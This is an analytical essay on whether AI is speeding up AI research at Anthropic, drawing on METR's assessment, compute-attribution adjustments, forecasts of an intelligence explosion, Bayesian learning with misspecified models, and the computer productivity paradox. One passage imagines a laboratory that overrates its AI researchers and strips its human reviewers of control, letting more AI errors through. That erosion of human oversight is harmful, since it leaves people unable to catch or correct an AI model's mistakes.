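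If AI multiplies labour by K and the company also multiplies experimental computing by K, labour accounts for 55% of the acceleration and computing for 45%. Applying that split to METR's 80% gives 44% for AI and 36% for computing. For AI to keep a share of 80%, computing could have grown by a factor of only about K^0.3. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary, reports Tadepalli's main caveat that if computing becomes much more expensive as a company uses more of it, the company will buy less and AI's share will rise. For AI to reach 80%, the price would have to go up by about 2.5 times with each doubling of computing.

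Whether to subtract the effect of the extra computing from AI's contribution depends on the question. If Anthropic assigned more chips to research because AI had made researchers more productive, AI led to the whole 80%. But 44% is the relevant figure for the attribution claim, which separates AI's work from added computing power, and for self-sustaining feedback, which has to work with a fixed stock of chips. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company proposes to publish figures on how it allocates computing, which would help.

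### How much faster researchers would have to be

METR's result also bears on how much AI has sped up researchers. Cotra points out that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have much more than doubled researchers' speed. Faster researchers do not make training runs grow any faster, so Cotra estimates that software progress would have to be 2 to 3 times as fast. If labour and experimental computing matter about equally to software progress, labour would have to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.

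Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so the uplift must keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore roughly estimates the present uplift at about 10, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic staff informally report about 12, but the earlier surveys are a reason not to treat this as confirmation.

The required uplift is smaller if AI caused only part of the doubling. The table uses Redwood Research's conversion from the section on coding assistants and assumes computing power stays on its old trend. It measures AI's share of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, so 80% of a doubling is a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74. It doesn't account for Cotra's point about ideas running out.

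| AI's share of the acceleration | Pace of progress due to AI | Staff uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 | 5.3 |
| 80% (METR's guess) | 1.74 | 3.9 |
| 44% (Tadepalli's adjustment) | 1.36 | 2.2 |
| 0% (nostalgebraist's suggestion) | 1.00 | 1.0 |

METR's guess implies an uplift close to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's research staff reported in March. METR and Redwood Research doubted that figure at the time, and they could have been right even if METR's guess is also right, because Anthropic's models have improved since. Tadepalli's adjustment implies a lower uplift, between Redwood Research's earlier guess of 1.55 and the 2.83 that Kwa calculated from merged code. The studies of individual developers are therefore more consistent with the lower estimate, although few of them tested the latest models or anyone doing AI research.

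### From faster progress to self-sustaining feedback

Cotra writes in the essay's subtitle that a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Cotra makes this conditional on the acceleration compounding, and METR's data do not test that condition well. In the earlier example with λ = 0.7, the doubling time also fell sharply when AI researchers arrived, from 12 months to 7.4, before progress slowed again.

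In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers the assessment's evidence on each stage of the loop separately. In the first stage, more capable AI provides more research labour. Davidson finds this stage much stronger than expected, because about two years' worth of progress on the index seems to have produced a very large increase in labour.

In the second stage, extra labour adds to total research effort, unless a shortage of computing for experiments limits its effect. A doubling of the pace without faster growth in training compute is evidence against the most extreme view of this bottleneck, that extra labour hardly helps. It is consistent with the more moderate view that computing will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks over the next twelve months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several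 possible bottlenecks. Davidson changes his view of this stage only slightly.

In the third stage, research effort turns into better AI. If non-AI factors made progress easier in late 2025, as METR believes, a given amount of effort achieved more than Davidson had thought. Someone who doubts the first stage because they doubt that AI caused the acceleration therefore has reason to raise their estimate of the third, unless other inputs such as hiring or experimental computing also sped up. Tadepalli argued ten days later that experimental computing probably did speed up. If so, the assessment is weaker evidence about all three stages.

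Taking the stages together, Davidson now considers an intelligence explosion moderately more likely, but thinks it "could still go either way". METR's observations of the work itself are also inconclusive. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

Estimates of the loop's strength from before the assessment differed widely. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a September essay, argued that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If its strength is the product of Davidson's three stages, doubling the first would still leave it 2.5 to 5 times too weak. An observer who accepted that estimate could therefore believe everything METR reported and still expect progress to slow.

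Cunningham and colleagues' model, which Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham presented for METR in July, had also put the feedback below the threshold, but rising. The assessment provides new information about one part of such a model, AI's current contribution to research, but much less about β, the rate at which improvements become harder to find. A larger contribution would move the estimate towards the threshold, but nobody can tell from this alone whether the estimate would cross it.

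### How forecasts changed in November

The largest documented change came from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had assigned a probability of less than 4% to a speed-up of that size by November. If a rival model had assigned it 40%, the odds favouring that model over theirs would now have risen by a factor of at least 10.

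Their forecasts are mainly about a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All the authors now think it will probably arrive in 2027 if companies do not deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. For comparison, a simple model that Kwa published in February put 99% automation of AI research at around 2032.

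For part of the new forecast, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in these futures was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May gave later dates, because it ruled out many of the futures with the steepest growth. This method applies Bayes' rule by simulation, but the result depends on a small set of runs that were unlikely under the model. The group's simpler methods mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Several of them use the same data from Anthropic, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasts would be.

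Other forecasters changed their views by different amounts. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year, according to Mowshowitz. METR's guess is far above this range, and Tadepalli's 1.36 is just above it. Before the assessment, Greenblatt's condition for radically shorter timelines was a real fourfold uplift. METR's guess implies almost exactly that under Redwood Research's formula. Davidson shifted strongly towards earlier automation, and Cotra calls the assessment the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. Mowshowitz changed his views only slightly because what people inside the companies were saying had already led him to expect rapid acceleration.

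The assessment did not change Naam's view. He wrote that Anthropic had forced METR to redact the most compelling evidence, and he based his case on data from OpenAI and Google instead. He and the AI Futures Project are therefore partly responding to different evidence, and this kind of disagreement can shrink if both sides give weight to both sets of data.

Most of the critics now accept that Anthropic's benchmark progress became substantially faster, though Naam questions whether benchmarks reflect real work. METR, Tadepalli and nostalgebraist still attribute the same scores to different causes.

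The people whose views on self-sustaining feedback changed most became more confident in it. This is not polarization in the strict sense, because none of these sceptics lowered their estimate in response to the assessment. Suppose a strong-feedback observer starts at 50% and gives METR's result a likelihood ratio of 3, while a weak-feedback observer starts at 2%, accepts Tadepalli's argument, and gives the same result a ratio of 1.5. Their estimates rise to 75% and 3%, but the log-odds gap between them grows from 3.9 to 4.6.

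Benoît and Dubra's theory predicts this lack of polarization when people see an unfamiliar kind of evidence. But the November responses are a weak test of the theory, because people who changed their minds had more reason to publish than people who saw nothing new.

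## Learning from a wrong model, and beliefs that produce their own evidence

In November 2026, observers attributed the same rise in Anthropic's scores to a steeper trend, a one-time jump or a late start on reinforcement learning. Someone who updates by Bayes' rule can weigh only the explanations they have thought of. A *misspecified model* is a set of hypotheses that leaves out the true process. Like a dogmatic prior, it gives the truth a probability of zero, so people who use it can update correctly on the data and still become almost certain of something false.

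### Where belief settles when the truth is missing

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out what happens in the long run. As observations accumulate, a person's belief becomes confined to the hypotheses that are closest to the truth among those they consider. The measure of closeness is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. If each outcome x really has probability p(x), and a hypothesis gives it probability q(x), the divergence is

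K(p, q) = the sum over all outcomes of p(x) × ln(p(x)/q(x))

On average, each observation raises the log-odds of the truth against the hypothesis by this amount. The amount is zero if the hypothesis gets every probability right, and positive otherwise.

Esponda and Pouzo (2014) give a short argument for Berk's result in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*. If a person considers only two hypotheses, both wrong, each observation raises the log-odds of the one closer to the truth by an average of the difference between their divergences from the truth. The odds of the closer hypothesis therefore grow exponentially with the number of observations.

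For example, suppose AI releases beat the earlier trend 60% of the time, but an observer considers only 50% and 75% as possible rates. The divergence from the true rate is 0.020 for 50% and 0.054 for 75%, a difference of 0.034. An observer who starts at even odds will typically favour 50% by about 30 to 1 after 100 releases and by about 900 to 1 after 200.

The hypothesis with the smallest divergence from the truth is not always the numerically nearest one. If the true rate is 5% and an observer considers only 1% and 10%, the observer settles on 10%, even though 1% is numerically nearer. The divergence is 0.017 for 10% and 0.041 for 1%. The 1% hypothesis does worse because it gives the events that do happen only a fifth of their true probability.

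Berk also showed that belief may never settle if several hypotheses are equally close to the truth. Suppose the true rate is 50% and the observer considers only 40% and 60%. Each release is equally likely to multiply or divide the observer's odds by 1.5. After 100 releases, the observer will typically favour one hypothesis by about 57 to 1, but later releases will eventually reverse that preference, and then reverse it again.

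Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to much larger families of hypotheses, including unknown regression curves. These theorems assume repeated draws from one fixed process. Growth that steepens towards a finite date does not provide such draws, so the theorems do not cover the next example, although it uses the same method of scoring hypotheses.

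### Jumps, setbacks and a runaway curve

Suppose software efficiency follows the earlier runaway example. The first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, so the curve becomes infinitely steep after 7.7 years. Ben's model allows only steady exponential growth with occasional one-off jumps, while Ada's allows only runaway growth with occasional setbacks. Both measure each year's gain in doublings, with a typical error of 0.25 doublings.

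The table also covers the opposite case, in which growth is actually steady at one doubling a year. Each observer fits the first three years of data and then explains later misses as exceptions.

| Year | Gain if growth is runaway | Jump Ben needs | Gain if growth is steady | Setback Ada needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | none | 1.0 | none |
| 2 | 1.2 | none | 1.0 | none |
| 3 | 1.4 | none | 1.0 | none |
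| 4 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

When growth is runaway, Ben can fit the first three years with a steady 1.2 doublings a year and never miss by more than 0.2. To explain the faster growth after that, he might credit a new training method in year 4, a larger class of model in year 5 and a surge in spending in year 6. Each explanation could be reasonable on its own, but he needs a new one every year, and each has to account for a larger jump than the last.

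When growth is steady, Ada can fit the first three years equally well by assuming the first doubling takes about 14 months. After that, she might blame the lack of acceleration on a chip shortage, then a delayed data centre, then new regulations. She first expects the explosion in year 9.3. After seven years of steady growth, she expects it in year 10.5, so her date has slipped by little more than a year and now seems close.

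Ada might instead estimate from the data how much faster each doubling is than the last. If growth is steady, she will conclude that the speed-up is tiny. If the first doubling takes a year and each one after it takes 1% less time than the one before, the explosion is 100 years away. Her forecasts for the next year will then be almost perfect, but she will remain certain that an explosion is coming.

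Ben can explain each gain as a jump, but his model makes the gains much less probable than the true curve does. Suppose growth is runaway, and he expects a jump in one year out of five and considers all sizes up to six doublings equally likely. In each of years 5 to 7, the measured gain is typically about 29 times as probable on the true curve as on Ben's model, because he spreads his probability over many possible jumps. Together, the three gains are about 24,000 times as probable on the true curve. Someone who had given that curve a prior of one in a thousand would now be about 96% sure of it. Ben gave it zero, so he learns only that jumps are common. Even if he comes to expect one every year, each gain will still be about six times as probable on the true curve.

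### Policies that nobody tries

Ada and Ben receive the same data whatever they do, but a laboratory or a government partly decides what it will observe. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, describe a situation in which everyone acts optimally given their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that actually happens. Their beliefs about what would follow from other actions may be wrong, but nobody takes those actions, so nobody sees evidence against the beliefs.

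Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, describe an international agency that sets policy for two countries. Foreign investment creates 3 units of value per country if the investor gets a monopoly and 4 if it has to compete. Investors prefer monopolies, so when only one country refuses to grant them, all the investment goes to the other. The agency therefore sees a value of 0 without a monopoly and an average of 3.3 with one. It keeps the monopolies and never discovers that if both countries refused, investors would still come and each country would get 4.

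Some false beliefs lead people to act in ways that reveal the error. In another of their examples, a ruler taxes the harvest heavily only in wartime. An economist sees that heavy taxes raise 4 units and light taxes 1, and recommends heavy taxes every year. The peasants stop planting, revenue falls to zero and the ruler learns that the advice was wrong. A false belief that stops people from trying a good policy can last much longer. It doesn't always do more harm, though, because patient people experiment more and may find the good policy anyway.

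None of this work is about AI, so the discussion of laboratories and governments below applies the theory rather than reporting findings. Suppose a government could obtain AI companies' internal data for $10 million a year. Early warning would be worth $200 million if feedback is self-sustaining and nothing otherwise. A government that puts the probability of self-sustaining feedback at 2% expects a benefit of $4 million, so it does not ask for the data. It then sees only public figures, and if these fit its belief, it makes the same choice the next year. A government that starts at 10% expects a benefit of $20 million, so it asks for the data and can find out if it is wrong.

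The doubtful government could escape this cycle by also counting the value of what it would learn for later years, or by making a smaller request, such as data from one randomly chosen company a year.

### When actions change which hypothesis fits best

Esponda and Pouzo combine Berk's result with this dependence on actions. In a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*, each person acts optimally given their beliefs, and believes only the hypotheses in their model that are closest to the truth. Closeness is averaged over the person's actions, weighted by how often they take each one. If the model contains the truth, a Berk–Nash equilibrium reduces to a self-confirming equilibrium.

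In one of their examples, a seller can charge 2 or 10. Buyers purchase 34 units at the low price, for revenue of 68, and 2 at the high price, for revenue of 20. The seller assumes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, but rules out lines as steep as the true one. If the seller always charges 2, the best-fitting line the seller allows predicts 10 sales at the high price, for revenue of 100. The seller therefore tries the high price and sells only 2 units. This lowers the seller's estimate of demand, but further sales at the low price raise it again. In equilibrium, the seller charges 10 once in every 36 periods and believes that both prices bring in about 67.

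Esponda and Pouzo prove that if people's behaviour settles down, it settles on an equilibrium of this kind. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) point out in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* that behaviour may not settle.

A laboratory that expects feedback could produce evidence for it in a similar way. Suppose it gives automated research 10% of its chips, then 20%, 40% and 80% in successive years. The AI systems doing the research do not improve, and their output grows with their chips to the power 0.45, the exponent in Redwood Research's rough conversion. Their output then rises by 37% each year. If the laboratory's model treats output as a direct measure of the AI systems' ability, the best-fitting hypothesis is that their ability is growing by 37% a year, which seems to justify giving them more chips.

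Meanwhile, human-led research's share of the chips falls from 90% to 20% and its output falls by about half, so it looks obsolete. The pattern ends only when automated research has 80% of the chips, because its share cannot double again. A laboratory with a growing stock of chips could keep the pattern going for longer.

A laboratory that expects no feedback could make the opposite mistake. It gives automated research few chips, gets little from it and concludes that AI has little to contribute. Either laboratory could learn more by assigning chips to comparable projects at random.

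### A laboratory that overrates its AI systems

Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, study someone who is certain that their ability is higher than it is and tries to learn about something else, such as how good their colleagues are. In the simplest version,

output = ability + colleagues' quality − loss from misjudging colleagues

The loss grows with the gap between how the person treats colleagues and how the colleagues deserve to be treated, given their quality. Suppose that the person's true ability and the colleagues' true quality are both 0, and that the loss is 0.75 times the gap. The person believes their own ability is 1. They start by treating colleagues correctly, expect an output of 1 and get 0.

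If they could not change how they treated colleagues, they would conclude that quality was −0.57 and stop there. But they can, so they treat colleagues as less capable than they are, and output falls to −0.43. They blame the colleagues for this too and adjust again. The process ends when they believe that quality is −4, and expected and actual output are both −3.

| Person's error about own ability | Loss per unit of misjudgment | Final belief about colleagues | Output lost |
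|---|---|---|---|
| 1 too high | 0.75 | −4 | 3 |
| 1 too high | 0.9 | −10 | 9 |
| 1 too low | 0.75 | +0.57 | 0.43 |
| 1 too low | 0.9 | +0.53 | 0.47 |

When mistakes do more damage, an overconfident person ends up further from the truth because they have more bad results to explain. Underconfidence limits itself. A person who underrates themselves does better than expected and credits their colleagues, but the resulting mistakes lower output, which makes them less optimistic about those colleagues.

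*Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* reports a laboratory experiment that supports this theory. Letting biased people experiment to gather new information did not help them, and sometimes made their beliefs worse. However, the pattern depends on what confidence leads people to do. *Rationally Misplaced Confidence* (Lemoine, 2018) considers people who learn about their own ability and work harder when they are more confident. If they believe that hard work reliably pays off, they lose overconfidence faster than underconfidence. If they believe that hard work makes their results depend more on luck, they end up overconfident on average.

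Heidhues and colleagues note that the inflated belief could be about a technology instead of oneself. A laboratory might overrate its AI researchers and be unsure how good its human reviewers are. When results disappoint, it keeps trusting the AI, blames the reviewers and gives them less control, even though they are the people most likely to find the AI's mistakes. More errors then get through, and the worse results make the reviewers look even less competent.

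Heidhues and colleagues find that even a person who starts out unsure of their ability reaches the same final belief about the other factor if they see their own contribution too favourably. Staff who overestimate how much AI helps them, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did, could introduce this kind of bias.

### Noticing that a model is wrong

The overconfident person's final belief predicts average output correctly, and Heidhues and colleagues prove that it also passes a test of whether the errors are distributed as expected. More data of the same kind will therefore not show that the belief is wrong. The data do contain signs that Ben's model is wrong, but he has to look for them.

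Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2023), in *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, theorize that people often overlook evidence against their own model because the model makes that evidence seem useless. Someone who is sure that colds last a long time without medicine will track their recovery only when they take it, so they may keep buying a useless medicine even though the evidence is available. Ben likewise has no reason to record the size and spacing of the jumps if he thinks they are unrelated.

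People can still discover such errors by accident, when another task makes them collect the data that reveals them. If Ben had to budget for each year's total gain, he would notice that he kept having to include a jump. A newcomer who had not yet learned what to ignore might notice sooner. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues find that models that leave out something relevant tend to last longer than models that draw needless distinctions, because people who draw a distinction collect the data that would show it doesn't matter.

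People also need an alternative explanation before they have good reason to give up a model. Any exact sequence of 1,000 fair coin tosses is extremely improbable, so improbability alone is no reason to stop believing that a coin is fair. A thousand heads in a row is a good reason, because a biased coin is far more likely to produce it.

*Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) models people who use one model at a time and switch when a rival model makes the data more probable by a chosen factor. If Ben used a factor of 100 and compared his model with the true curve, he would typically switch by the end of year 6, because the data from years 5 and 6 together favour the true curve by about 840 to 1.

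Ba proves that a wrong model can survive every possible rival only if it supports a self-confirming equilibrium that the person's behaviour can settle into, and if the person starts with beliefs close to that equilibrium. Extreme pessimism about the stock market can therefore last longer than extreme optimism, because pessimists stay out and learn nothing while optimists invest and see the results. The government that never asks for data is in the same position as the pessimists. However, if there is no limit on the number of rivals a person considers, one of them will fit the noise well enough to displace even a true model, so someone who compares many should demand stronger evidence before switching.

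Observers of AI progress can check their own models in several ways:

- **Count the exceptions.** If jumps really happened in one year out of five, there would be only a 3% chance of four or more in seven years.
- **Look at the direction of the misses.** A sound forecast should be too high about as often as too low. Ben's steady rate is too low four years running, which has a 1 in 16 chance if each direction is equally likely.
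- **Track revisions.** A takeoff date that slips every year is a warning sign, as is an estimate of how common jumps are that keeps rising.
- **Change what produces the data.** When actions shape the evidence, forecasts can look sound even though the model is wrong. A laboratory could hold its teams' chips constant for a few months and see whether automated research still speeds up.

By these standards, explaining Anthropic's recent scores by a single jump is not suspicious. It would become suspicious if the explanation required another jump every year, just as repeated delays should count against someone who predicts an explosion.

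### Small errors about other people

Many observers also learn from what others do, and small mistakes about other people can do more damage than equally small mistakes about data. In *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*, Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020) find that one person who receives an endless series of signals, and slightly misreads how they depend on the truth, ends up slightly wrong. But when people learn mostly from one another, an arbitrarily small error about what others are like can make everyone certain of the same false conclusion, whatever the truth is.

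A simplified version applied to AI shows how. People want to know how strongly AI speeds up AI research, on a scale from 0 to 1, and they can see what share of companies bet heavily on automated research. If everyone believes the strength is w,

true share = 30% + 40% × w

People slightly underestimate how much companies differ in their willingness to take risks. They therefore expect a share of 29% + 42% × w, which is always within one percentage point of the actual share.

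Suppose the true strength is 0.9 and everyone's early private evidence points to 0.9. The share of companies that bet is then 66%, slightly below the 66.8% that people expected, so they lower their estimate to 0.88. Slightly fewer companies then bet, and people lower their estimate again, to 0.86. After 50 rounds the estimate is about 0.53, and it eventually settles at 0.5, where the expected and true shares are both 50%, so nobody sees anything wrong. If the true strength were 0.1, the estimate would rise to 0.5 in the same way.

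Frick and colleagues describe this kind of learning as "decoupled" from the truth. The early private evidence depended on the effect's actual strength, but the later evidence depends only on what other people believe. If people keep getting fresh private evidence, their beliefs keep depending on the truth, though weak evidence hardly helps. People can also still learn despite larger errors when they have fewer possibilities to tell apart.

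Observers run this risk when they use AI companies' spending, or one another's forecasts, to judge whether AI research is accelerating itself. To avoid it, they need a regular source of evidence that does not depend on what others believe, such as repeated tests of how much research AI systems can do on a fixed stock of chips.

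## The computer productivity paradox

Economists spent much of the 1990s arguing about whether computers were speeding up economic growth. In 1987 the growth economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Companies were spending heavily on computers, yet labour productivity (output per hour of work) was growing about half as fast as it had before 1973. The dispute over this *Solow paradox* resembles the one over AI research, because people with the same figures disagreed about what a new technology was doing. Later data have tested some of their predictions.

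| Period | Average yearly growth in US output per hour |
|---|---|
| 1950–1972 | 2.7% |
| 1973–1995 | 1.4% |
| 1995–2004 | about 3% |
| 2005–2019 | about 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to end of 2025 | 2.2% |

The first two rates are from Gordon's *Was the Economy of the 1990s a New One?* (2000), which dates the start of the slow period to mid-1972. The third is from Frey's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), and the last is from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). Output per hour doubles in about 23 years at 3% annual growth and in 50 years at 1.4%.

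### Rival explanations for the missing gains

Zvi Griliches, an economist at Harvard, argued in 1994 that the gains were probably real but did not show up in the statistics. More than 70% of private investment in computers had gone to trade, finance, insurance, property and other services, where output is hard to measure. For example, banks usually did not charge customers for using cash machines, so the convenience of the machines added nothing to measured output.

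Triplett (1998), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, agreed that measurement errors probably made productivity growth look slower than it was. But a constant error cannot explain why growth fell. For mismeasurement to explain the fall, the errors would have had to get worse after 1973, or the badly measured industries would have had to expand a lot, and Triplett thought the slowdown was too sudden for either. Productivity growth was also weak in some industries with no well-known measurement problems, such as stone, clay and glass.

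Oliner and Sichel (1994), in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, asked how large an effect people should have expected. They used a standard formula:

computers' contribution to growth = computers' share of total income × growth rate of the stock of computers

According to their later paper, *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000), the stock of computer hardware grew by about 17% a year in 1991–95. But computers earned only 1.4% of total income, so they added about a quarter of a percentage point to yearly growth. Even if computers earned much higher returns than other equipment, as some economists believed, the contribution would have been only 0.3 or 0.4 points. Either contribution was too small to reverse a slowdown of more than a full point.

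In 1990 the economic historian Paul David gave a reason to expect a delay. Electric power had little effect on productivity in US factories until the early 1920s, four decades after the first central power station opened. By then, electric motors supplied just over half of factories' mechanical power. The full benefit came only when owners gave each worker a separate motor, rearranged their buildings and trained staff to make more decisions. Manufacturing productivity grew by more than 5% a year in the 1920s, according to History News Network.

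Triplett doubted the comparison with electricity because computing became cheap much faster. The price of computing power fell more than two-thousandfold in about 45 years, while electricity prices began to fall only in electricity's fourth decade. Companies had therefore replaced their mechanical calculators long before. They had also computerised their most valuable tasks first, so new uses were likely to be worth less than earlier ones.

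Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt studied companies instead of the whole economy. In *Estimating the Contribution of Computers to Productivity Growth*, they found that computers contributed positively and significantly to growth at 600 large US firms between 1987 and 1994. This is compatible with weak national figures if computers were still a small share of all capital. Some of a firm's gains can also come at other firms' expense. For instance, a trader with faster information can profit from slower traders without adding to total output.

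Others thought computers were less useful than people had hoped. Triplett cites a 1998 newspaper report that companies abandoned 42% of their information-technology projects. He also warns against judging the pace of progress by counting new things. The average US grocery store stocked 2,200 products in 1948, 9,000 in 1972 and 19,000 in 1994. It added more products in the second period, but its range roughly quadrupled in the first and only doubled in the second. Likewise, a growing list of AI discoveries shows acceleration only if its percentage growth rate is rising.

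### What changed minds around 2000

Productivity growth picked up sharply at the end of 1995. Oliner and Sichel repeated their calculation in February 2000 and found that growth had risen from about 1.6% a year in the first half of the 1990s to nearly 2.7% in the second. They attributed about two-thirds of the increase to information technology, with almost half a point coming from companies' growing use of it and another quarter of a point from efficiency gains in making computers and chips.

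Their method had hardly changed. The stock of computers was now growing about twice as fast and earned a slightly larger share of income, so hardware added 0.6 points a year to growth instead of a quarter of a point. The new result was more persuasive than it would have been from economists who had always credited computers, because the same formula had earlier given the opposite answer.

Gordon used many of the same figures but concluded that the paradox "survives intact" for most of the economy. He attributed about half a point of the recent growth to the economic boom, which tends to raise output per hour temporarily. Most of the remaining acceleration came from the production of computers and other durable goods. In the rest of the economy, where most computers were used, he found an acceleration of only 0.05 points after further adjustments, although the extra investment in computers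 should have added 0.33.

As with METR's assessment of Anthropic, both sides accepted the acceleration but disagreed about its cause.

Gordon also reported in June 2000 that Solow had admitted the paradox was obsolete. Two years later, in *Interview with Robert Solow* (Clement, 2002), Solow was more cautious, saying that the paradox "has dissipated in part" but that it was not certain computers had caused the acceleration. He guessed that over the next five to ten years productivity would grow half a point to a point faster than in the 1970s, but much more slowly than in the late 1990s.

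*Productivity Growth in the 2000s* gave four reasons to expect faster productivity growth than simple models predicted. One was that people would spend a larger share of their money on information technology as it became cheaper. Growth stayed high for a few more years, but after 2004 it fell back to about 1.5% a year, even as smartphones and fast internet spread.

The slowdown reopened the question. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to U.S. Economy* (2021), some economists think it was a return to the growth rates of 1974–1995. On that view, the fast decade was the exception, and computers had raised the level of productivity once without permanently raising its growth rate. Someone who agreed with David could reply that companies had not finished reorganising, and the national figures fitted both explanations.

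### The productivity J-curve

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson combined the ideas of delay and mismeasurement. Companies that adopt a technology with many uses also have to redesign jobs, train people and organise their data. National statistics count the hours people spend on this work but mostly omit the value it creates from output. Measured productivity is therefore too low while companies do this work, and grows too fast once it pays off. On a chart, the dip and later rise look like a J.

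Suppose a company has 100 workers, each of whom makes one unit of goods a year. For three years, ten of them reorganise the company around a new technology instead. Each year of their work lets the company make two more units in every later year. True output includes the reorganisation, valued at the ten units of goods the company gives up each year.

| Year | Goods produced | Value of reorganisation | Measured productivity growth | True productivity growth |
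|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | | |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | −10% | 0% |
| 2 | 92 | 10 | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 94 | 10 | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 106 | 0 | 12.8% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 106 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Productivity rose by about 2% a year for three years and then stopped growing, but someone who saw only the goods would think the technology had failed in year 1 and produced a huge gain in year 4.

The size and length of the dip depend on how long the reorganisation lasts. In 1999 Michael Kiley, an economist at the Federal Reserve, estimated that the costs of adjusting to computers had outweighed their benefits since the mid-1970s. He also estimated that computers would add about half a percentage point to yearly growth once the investment boom ended. Oliner and Sichel objected that companies continue to need support, training and maintenance after adopting computers. The same may be true of AI if companies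 must reorganise for each new generation of models. If the ten workers in the example never went back to making goods, the company would not produce 100 units again until year 6.

Believers in a technology can also use the J-curve to explain away weak productivity figures. Suppose an observer thinks weak figures after three years have a 90% chance if AI will transform the economy and a 95% chance if it won't. Such figures should lower the observer's odds of a transformation by only about 5%. But if the chances of weak figures after 15 years are 30% and 90%, seeing them should lower the odds by two-thirds. People who cite the J-curve should therefore say when they expect productivity to rise. They could also check whether companies are spending as many hours on reorganisation as the theory requires.

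### The same dispute about AI

US output per hour rose by 2.1% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). That is close to the average since late 2019, so it shows no acceleration. Single quarters are a poor guide because growth varies so much between them. The annual rate was 0.3% in the first quarter of 2026 (Quartz, 2026) and 3.6% in the third (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026).

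Company surveys show a similar gap between reported productivity gains and profits. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), eight in ten respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit. Some may have overestimated their gains, as the developers in METR's first trial did, and some may have spent the time they saved on work of little value. Profits are also an imperfect measure of productivity, because competition can force companies to pass gains on to customers.

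Gao Ya (2026), writing for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. More than 80% said AI had not measurably affected their company's productivity or employment over the past three years. But the executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. If everyone used it that much and got two hours' work done in that time, it would save a little over 1% of a 40-hour week. Spread over three years, that would add about 0.4 percentage points to yearly productivity growth, which is easy to miss in such noisy figures. Oliner and Sichel (1994) made the same argument about computers.

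Large productivity gains in particular uses can also coexist with weak gains across the whole economy, as they did for computers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*, reports that Goldman Sachs found no meaningful relationship across the whole economy but found gains of about 30% in two specific uses.

Economists disagree about what will happen next. Frey expects AI to do less for productivity than computers did. He prefers a productivity measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that corrects for how hard people and machines are working. It grew by only 0.2% in the year to the end of 2025. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD told Feng Difan (2026), also of Yicai, that productivity relative to all inputs had been falling in 2026 and that there had been no "AI miracle".

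In the same article Jason Furman, a former White House economist, is more optimistic. He estimates that AI has added perhaps half a percentage point in total since 2019. He expects labour productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, far below the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley predict. He thinks about a tenth of companies have learned to get large gains from AI, most have not yet used it on a large scale, and others are on the falling part of the J-curve.

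The economist Alex Imas changed his mind this year, writing in the March update to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (2026) that a large upward revision to the national figures shows signs of gains from AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) attribute the recent improvement mostly to factors that came before generative AI, though they still think AI is likely to have large and lasting effects. The timing favours their explanation of the improvement, since AI cannot have caused one that began before companies used it, though it may have helped to sustain it.

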